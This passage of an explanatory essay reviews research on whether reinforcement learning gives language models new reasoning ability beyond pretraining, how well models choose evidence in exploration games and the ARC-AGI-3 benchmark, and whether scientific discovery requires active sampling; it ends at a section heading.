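A model can improve at k = 1 while getting worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model's expected score is 99% and the trained model's is 50%.

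Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared five base models of 7 to 32 billion weights to versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. When the researchers did a training run themselves, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

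A base model might reach a correct numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest successes. On the hardest school arithmetic problems it solved, at least one attempt was properly reasoned in 24 cases out of 25. Programming tests, which lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass, gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already been through some post-training. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, but they checked only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't give them new ways to reason.

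This is good evidence about the problems tested, but pass@k is a generous measure of ability. Someone who needs one answer and can't check it gets little from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. The distinction between reliability and ability also fails on long tasks, where training that only makes each step more reliable can make the whole task possible in practice. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time.

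### Going beyond the base model

It is hard to tell whether an ability is new when nobody knows exactly what was in the corpus. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained networks with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained copies with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples at different levels of difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

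On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the model practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. This practice even helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Practice on questions that were too easy or too hard didn't reliably produce these gains. Ordinary mathematics tests may therefore show little new ability because base models have already seen much similar material.

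The same study shows how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. The researchers posed the same calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When at most 0.1% of the pretraining data used a particular setting, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to that setting. When 1% did, the skill transferred well, even though those examples were of the simplest kind. The study also tested midtraining, which here meant more next-token prediction on prepared text. For the same amount of computation, midtraining on suitable problems followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, so the best result came from combining passive training with practice.

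Longer training might also extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier ProRL project as evidence that long, carefully controlled runs can do this. Length alone isn't enough, since pass@256 fell as training went on in the run by Yue and colleagues.

Cai and colleagues blame groups in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem one time in 100, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.16%. The model therefore gets almost nothing to learn from on the problems that would teach it something new.

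To get round this, they first let the model make 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what it could do. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near that limit, and the model learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times with each of five models and tested the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The five models had failed on 538 problems (counting a problem once for each model that failed on it). After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others they had solved before.

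This shows that training can take a model past its earlier limit, but it doesn't show that practice was the cause. The procedure included a teacher's solutions, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning. At least three of the five starting models had also been through post-training, so they weren't base models in the sense used here.

Some problems may have gone unsolved because of the test conditions. One starting model, which had learned by imitating a DeepSeek reasoning model, scored 15.2% on MATH500, although DeepSeek reports 92.8% for an older model of similar size and origin. For another, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new procedure did. So practice without a teacher can sometimes raise pass@256 too, unless the low starting score was also due to the test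 conditions.

### Getting more out of an untouched base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more probable, a better way of choosing among a base model's answers might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling whole answers in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the base model gives the answer. An answer twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as likely to be chosen.

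Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions differs from sharpening those of each token. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same solution. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to one of three solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.2. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power reduces A's chance of being chosen to 16%. Applying the same power to whole solutions raises it to 84%, because A leads to the single most probable solution.

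A model can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used a method that approximates this kind of sampling. The program writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It always keeps the rewrite if this improves a score based on the base model's own probabilities, and sometimes keeps it otherwise. It uses no outside information about whether an answer is right. After ten revisions, it moves on to the next block.

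| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (% correct) | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, more cautious token choices | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, the new method achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and more cautious token choices alone achieved 67%. The base model must therefore already have had most of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to add on this test. Under the definitions used here, the program was choosing what to compute next, not sampling actively. The method needed almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though a later version in *Power-SMC* (2026) was 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

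Karan and Du's method does much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a base model with 4 billion weights on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's method didn't improve the score consistently, and more of its answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. Even on MATH-500, it achieved only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That figure is low partly because the base model in this comparison was already choosing tokens more cautiously, which had accounted for most of the improvement in Karan and Du's test.

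Zhang, Lu and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain. In a typical answer of about 6,200 tokens, that is still about 250 interventions, each of which can change everything that follows.

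Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the gain, but making it write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%. DeepSeek had noticed R1-Zero using "wait" much more often as it learned to reconsider its work, but evidently the word helps only in the right place. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. It seems that the base model could already do most of the reasoning, and that reinforcement learning taught it to make better choices along the way.

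With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%. The combination solved 67.5%, though chance could explain its lead over the base model. This shows that the trained model's choices were more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, but, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

### Learning from another model's practice

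A model can also gain much of this skill by imitating one trained by reinforcement learning, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models to predict them token by token, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also took the 32-billion-weight base model used for one of these and trained it directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

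| Test (% correct) | Imitated R1's examples | Practised by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The distilled model did better on every test. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion weights got 28.9% on AIME, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%. Distillation can make a model more reliable and also extend what it can do. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-weight model stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model.

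The distilled student is a passive learner, because DeepSeek prepared its training examples in advance and nothing the student wrote affected them. The student still benefited from active sampling, because R1 had made and corrected many mistakes before it wrote those examples.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human solutions often omit the steps where someone checks or reconsiders an idea, while R1's reasoning contains many such steps. This may be why R1's examples are such good teaching material, since they give the student something like a record of failed attempts. It also answers part of Han and colleagues' argument, because a passive learner can evidently pick up a good deal of reasoning from a fixed corpus that contains it.

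Distillation isn't a yoked experiment, because the student learned from work that a much larger model produced after its training, not from the attempts and scores that model had learned from. In a yoked experiment, two identical models would train on the same attempts and scores, but only one of them would have made the attempts. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive game players did badly in a similar arrangement, and a passive language model might too, because the mistakes it trained on wouldn't always be the ones it would make itself. DeepSeek's comparison shows only that a student can learn more from a good teacher's work than from its own practice.

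### What follows for the learning claim

These results suggest that a company developing today's best models would probably fall behind if it gave up reinforcement learning and also refused to train on the output of models that had used it. Reinforcement learning produces large gains on hard problems that a program can check, and cleverer sampling from a base model hasn't matched those gains on AIME. DeepSeek's researchers also expect that exceeding human ability may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

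The much stronger learning claim is that no system becomes capable without choosing some of its own training data. The 32-billion-weight student chose none of the examples it learned from and still solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A critic who dismisses base models and considers reasoning models the real achievement has to explain why this student isn't a counterexample. The critic can reply that its skill came from R1's practice, but that is the origin claim. Even if every strong reasoner owed something to reinforcement learning, it would be enough for one model to practise and others to train on the results.

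R1's skill came from pretraining as well as practice. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller base models, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, so every attempt would fail and every advantage would be zero. The artificial tasks that Han and colleagues propose might avoid this. But in the models people use now, reinforcement learning has correct attempts to reward only because passive pretraining already enabled the model to solve some of the problems.

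## How well language models choose evidence when they act

A language model in use often has to decide what information to look for. A coding assistant decides which file to open, and a model answering a medical question may need to ask about a symptom first. Models don't practice this during pretraining. If passive pretraining has a lasting effect, they should be worse at choosing evidence than at reasoning about evidence someone else has chosen. A few recent experiments measure the two skills separately.

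### Four buttons

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. On each turn the game may cover up to three buttons, so the player can't always choose among all four. After between 2 and 15 presses, the player must name the biased button, and only that answer is scored.

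The best press depends on what has happened so far. At the start, each button has a 0.25 chance of being the biased one, and pressing any of them yields 0.10 bits on average. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. The chance that A is biased rises to

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

Pressing A again would now yield 0.13 bits of information on average, and pressing another button 0.09, so the player should stay with A. If A had shown green, its chance would have fallen to 0.06. A second press would then yield only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.12 for another button, so the player should switch to another button.

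Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the language models played more than 55,000 in all. To separate sampling from inference, the researchers calculated how often each player would have been right if it had drawn the best conclusion from the presses it made. The difference between that figure and the player's actual score is due to poor inference. The gap between that figure and the score of a near-optimal program that chose its own presses is due to poor sampling.

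People named the right button in about 61% of games on average, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of people did about seven points better. Letting a model reason at length raised its score, but nearly all of the gain came from better inference, where some models beat the human players. Sampling improved only modestly, with the best reasoning models coming close to the lower three-quarters of people but staying well behind the top quarter.

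Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a formula to each player's choices. One number in the formula measures how strongly the evidence so far affects the next press, and another measures how strongly it affects the final answer. A value of zero means the evidence has no effect.

| Player | Effect on the next press | Effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, in two groups | 0.38 and 0.62 | 1.18 and 1.70 |
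| GPT-5, little reasoning | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 0.08 | 2.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, little reasoning | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| Near-optimal program | 0.61 | 9.97 |

According to the formula, one green result multiplies people's odds of pressing the same button next, rather than another, by 0.54 or 0.37. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, it multiplies those odds by 0.88. So GPT-5 is almost as likely to press a button after it shows green as before, although it uses that result well in its final answer.

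The fitted numbers are approximate. The formula assumes that evidence has the same influence throughout a game, and Guiomar and colleagues say that it describes some sampling choices poorly. The models could also waste a turn by choosing a covered button, while the screens shown to people prevented this. A later version of the study, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, reports that activity inside one reasoning model tracks the beliefs that the formula predicts. This suggests that a model can represent reasonably well which button is biased and still not use that information to choose the next one.

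Two of the models, both called Centaur, were trained further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Their fitted numbers were almost exactly zero for both presses and answers. Imitating people's choices is evidently not always enough to learn how to choose, though Lampinen and colleagues' agents did learn this from records of a nearly perfect expert on closely related tasks.

### Finding what sets off a machine

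Developmental psychologists often use a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The machine follows either an "or" rule, where any blicket sets it off, or an "and" rule, where all the blickets have to be on it at once.

Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and the player knows that exactly two are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 possibilities.

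| First test | Possibilities in which it lights up | Possibilities in which it stays dark | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| A, B and C | 9 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| All four | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The best first test is a pair, because it halves the possibilities whether or not the machine lights up. But a player who assumes the "or" rule considers only six possibilities. Testing A alone then looks best, because it splits them three and three, while a pair splits them five and one. If the rule is really "and", no object lights the machine on its own, and it takes three single-object tests to eliminate as many possibilities as one test of a pair. A player who wrongly assumes the "or" rule therefore chooses tests that take longer to reveal the mistake.

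In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model could move one object on or off the machine at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "and" rule. A program that always made the most informative move solved both kinds of game every time, in a similar number of moves, so the "and" rule isn't harder in itself. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoner, sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

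The researchers then gave every model the same evidence to reason about. Under the "and" rule, all the models answered better with evidence the ideal program had gathered than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration was part of the problem. Most still made mistakes with the ideal program's evidence. The exception was DeepSeek's reasoner, which answered almost perfectly even though it was bad at collecting evidence itself.

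Pretraining may have contributed to this bias. In a smaller version of the task, four-year-olds who saw evidence for an "and" rule accepted it, while adults and most of the models still leaned towards "or". GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' bias comes from training on text written mainly by adults. If so, pretraining can pass on people's biases along with their discoveries. Having the model list possible rules and cross them off one by one reduced the bias considerably.

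*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with adults in a similar game, in which players could test any combination of four objects. The table shows how often each player identified both the objects and the rule.

| Player (% fully correct) | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63 | 96 |
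| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek chat | 4 | 46 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still trail the top human players under the "and" rule, but the researchers selected those players because they got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Its successful runs under that rule took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Neither was close to the theoretical minimum. The game has 32 possibilities if every possible set of objects is counted, so no strategy could be sure of the answer in fewer than five tests.

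The study also included a yoked experiment with people. Under the "and" rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests and results. A third group proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning experiments helps only if you see the results of your own. The third group may also have done badly because they were confused by results that didn't match the tests they had proposed.

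### Asking questions

Models seem to do better when they gather evidence by asking questions. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) adapts the board game Battleship so that two players work together. Four ships are hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. One player, the captain, can fire at up to 40 squares and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The other, the spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions.

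A question is most informative when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", and the spotter gets a fraction ε of answers wrong, the expected information is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability q. With ε at 0.1, a question with even odds yields 0.53 bits. One that has only a 10% chance of a "yes" yields 0.21.

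| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that yielded nothing | Targeting score (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.72 |

GPT-5 asked better questions and aimed better than the 42 human players, so the poor sampling in the button game is not a general limit on such models. Some of the difference between the two games may arise because people have written a great deal about guessing games in which a good question halves the possibilities, and very little about when to press a flashing button twice.

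The weaker models improved a lot with help from a program that kept track of the possible boards. When Llama-4-Scout proposed up to ten questions and the program chose the most informative, the yield per question rose to 0.47 bits, level with GPT-5. Llama could therefore write good questions but couldn't tell which ones were good. Better questions alone raised its targeting score only from 0.37 to 0.39, but the score rose to 0.74 when the program also picked the shots, so Llama's bigger weakness was in using the answers. When the program also decided when to ask and when to fire, Llama beat the human captains in 82% of matched games, up from 8%.

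### What tools add

The same study measured how much a tool helps the spotter, who sees the full board and answers the captain's questions. A model in this role could answer directly, reason in words first, or write a short Python program to work out the answer. People answered 92.5% of the questions correctly.

| Model (% correct) | Direct answer | Reasoning in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
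| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 80.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| o3 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the benefit had almost disappeared for the strongest. Averaged over 15 models, writing a program raised scores by 13.2 points over answering directly, and combining it with reasoning raised them by 14.7.

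This gain came from calculation, not new evidence. The spotter already had the whole board, and the model chose what the program would compute from it. A search engine can return facts the model never had, but much of the benefit of everyday tool use may come from calculation and checking, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' Brainfuck tests.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of exploration in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by trying things, and then win. In the earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, players see a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and have to solve the next one, so they don't choose any evidence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes those two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence".

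The score depends on how few actions the player takes, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level, the benchmark takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Using fewer actions than that person doesn't raise the score above 100%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

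At the launch in March 2026, people had solved all 135 environments. The best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and Grok-4.20 at 0%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores rose quickly after that.

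| 2026 | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps the model's reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps the model's reasoning | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to the paper, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. The December score is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

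Astra scored 62.7%, but it did not necessarily fail more than a third of the levels, because a model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about the same.

### Why the scores rose

Memory between moves explains a good part of the rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, once the history got too long, dropped the oldest moves. The model could see a list of recent actions with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text. OpenAI puts the average human tester's score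 at 48%.

A model that forgets why it pushed a block can't build on the result. The software let the models remember little of their exploration, so some of the early scores measured that limit more than the models' ability to explore.

The software that kept Astra's reasoning saved what the model had already worked out and supplied no knowledge of the games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, nevertheless credits the surrounding software with the near-perfect result. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made the same distinction in July. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer. Scores achieved with purpose-built software can mislead. At the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software made by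 hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, as The Decoder reported.

Memory can't be the whole explanation either. With the standard software, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra in just over a month. Unless the software changed a great deal, most of the gain came from the model.

Better reasoning is a likely cause. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of effort, and more effort helped a lot when memory was poor.

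| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard software, raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum cut the bill from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With its reasoning preserved, medium effort was already enough. Much of the extra thinking seems to have gone into repeating earlier reasoning that the standard software had not preserved.

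The remaining possibility is that OpenAI trained Astra on games of this kind. ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden, which rules out memorised solutions but not reinforcement learning on similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation also kept a set of its earlier puzzles hidden to limit contamination and overfitting.

Systems designed for these games can score above 70%. Tufa Labs won the foundation's own competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, using a system that runs offline. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that a team from Vienna came second, 1.40 points behind. So the published scores can't show how much of Astra's improvement came from general reasoning and how much from relevant practice.

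It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in choosing evidence. An ARC-AGI-3 score counts exploratory moves and winning moves together, so a player that learns a rule from two observations instead of six will use fewer moves even if it picks observations no better than before. The improvement may have come from better inference in this way, because extended reasoning helped the models in Guiomar and colleagues' study much more with inference than with sampling. Still, a model that uses fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels can't be wasting many of them.

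### Thinking without choosing

These experiments count against the use claim, that a system shows intelligence only while choosing its inputs, because they show that a system can reason well without choosing its evidence well. DeepSeek's reasoner explored badly but solved nearly every "and" game when someone else had gathered good evidence. In the button game, the strongest models matched or beat people at inference, although their presses hardly depended on what they had seen. People can also reason from evidence they didn't choose. Without choosing any tests, 45% of Samiei and colleagues' watchers identified the right objects, compared with about 6% expected from random guessing among the 16 possible sets.

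ARC-AGI-2 is an even more direct counterexample. In the 2026 competition, the Viennese team's system solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, which it had never seen before, with no way to ask for another example. When such a system explores possible answers internally, it is choosing what to compute. If a defender of the use claim counts that as choosing inputs, the claim is true of any program that searches for an answer.

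The claim is true in a weaker form, in which some tasks require active sampling but intelligence itself does not. If a game's rules are hidden, for example, nobody can learn them without acting, however clever they are.

### The missing test of base models

It is harder to tell whether passive pretraining affects how these models choose evidence, because nearly all of them had also been through post-training, and the strongest had been through extensive reinforcement learning. Astra's success therefore doesn't show that passive training alone produces a good explorer, and the failures may not be due to passive training. Grand and colleagues point out that developers usually optimise models to answer users' questions. This could teach a model to answer too soon, even if the base model would have been more willing to ask questions first.

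There is very little evidence on base models. Guiomar and colleagues tested one small model, Gemma 2B, that seems to have had only pretraining, and it played at random. Much larger models with instruction training, such as Llama 3.3 70B, also played at random, so the lack of post-training may not be the reason. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) mentions a benchmark by Dhole that includes a blicket task. Small language models did better on it as they got larger, but they were poor at revising their hypotheses. This tests inference rather than the choice of evidence. Lampinen and colleagues' test of Chinchilla comes closer to testing that choice, but it relied on worked examples.

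A better experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could take the released weights of Instella from each stage of its training and have every version play the button game, with a few sample games in the prompt so that the base model can play. If the presses began to follow the evidence only after reinforcement learning, that would suggest that choosing evidence takes practice. If they already followed it in the base model and stopped after instruction training, that would be the reverse of what the usual explanation predicts.

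## Whether discovery needs active sampling

In the button and blicket games, the experimenters knew the answer before the player started, whereas in research nobody knows it in advance. The discovery claim is that a passive learner may absorb everything people have recorded, but only active sampling can add to that record.

1. What people have recorded leaves many questions open.
2. Nobody can settle those questions by thinking harder about the record, so somebody has to make new observations.
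3. Most observations add nothing, and the informative ones are too rare to find by chance.
4. New knowledge therefore requires a system that chooses what to observe.

People who argue this way accept that a brilliant, well-read scientist will pick better experiments and need fewer of them, but they hold that the scientist will still need some. They also point out that researchers learn to judge which experiments are promising largely by running some in their own field. A model can learn part of that skill from papers and laboratory notes, but much of it is never written down.

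The third premise is really about how much time and effort discovery takes. Suppose one of 10,000 compounds kills a certain parasite. Testing them in random order takes about 5,000 tests on average, while a chemist who can narrow the field to 100 needs about 50. At one test a day, the random search takes about 14 years and the chemist's takes about seven weeks, but both find the compound. Similarly, a camera that photographs the same patch of sky every night may record a comet that nobody was looking for. So the discovery claim is, strictly speaking, false even for new facts about the world. Discovering those facts requires new observations, and choosing the observations well often makes the discovery practical.

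The second premise is true of some open questions and false of others, depending on what the record lacks.

| Kind of discovery | What the record lacks | What the discoverer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | A link between facts that people have recorded separately | What to read together |
| Derivation | A consequence of what people already accept | Which line of thought to follow |
| Observation | A fact that nothing in the record settles | Where to look, or what to change |

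### Combining what people have recorded

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson combined these findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment without examining any patients, though the suggestion was only a good guess until doctors tried it.

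A passive learner could make a discovery of this kind if its corpus contained both halves. It is hard to prove that one has done so, because someone may have already published the link. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom soon pointed out that the model had only found published solutions. If it found them by searching the web, it was sampling actively, but only from what people had already written.

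### Deriving what nobody has derived

Derivation needs no outside data. For example, one can factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, which succeeds at the 23rd prime, 83. Noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7² gives 83 × 97 without the 22 failed divisions, but both methods use only the number itself.

Models now do this with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Nine points in a square grid give 12 such pairs, and other arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. According to eWeek, the model was a general-purpose reasoner that OpenAI had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor built to search through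 proof strategies. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. An internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. The tokens it used would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at the rates for OpenAI's Sol model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

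People sometimes steer the model as it works. OpenAI (2026) describes going back and forth with its models by hand in February, when it attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems. It later decided that one attempt it had thought likely to be correct was wrong. Even a long prompt may contain little mathematics. After OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in enough effort. People still collaborate with models on the hardest problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, praises the note announcing the proof as beautifully human.

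In the May and August results, people chose the problems, the model chose which lines of thought to pursue, and nobody had to observe anything new. Choosing what to compute isn't active sampling as defined here. Silver and Sutton count new theorems among the things human data can't contain. They're right that the data lack them, but a system can derive a theorem without getting more data from the world, so the discovery claim is false for mathematics.

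These cases don't show what pretraining can do alone, because reasoning models also learn from their own scored attempts. That training may well be necessary for finding proofs this hard. A clean counterexample to the discovery claim would be a base model, or a student model trained only on fixed examples, that proved something new.

### Facts that somebody has to observe

Nobody can derive the boiling point of a new compound from mathematics alone. With the right physical laws and enough computing power, one could calculate it approximately, but people learned those laws by observation, and somebody would still want to check the answer. Simulation reduces the number of experiments a project needs if it is accurate in the ways that matter to the project.

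The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an example from August 2026, a project to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Anthropic gave two Claude models a long prompt, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. Claude chose where on each target a protein should bind, ran existing design programs, and used computation to screen out poor candidates.

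Claude therefore helped to choose what was worth making and measuring. Only a measurement can confirm that a protein binds. The design and folding programs also depended on earlier measurements, since researchers train such programs on known protein structures. Adaptyv Bio, in its own account of the project, concludes that Claude was at least expert-level at coordinating protein design tools, but not that AI can now cure all diseases. Here one system can propose an experiment, another can run it, and a third can interpret the result. Together they sample actively, even if the system that proposes experiments never receives the results.

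### Models trained on old text

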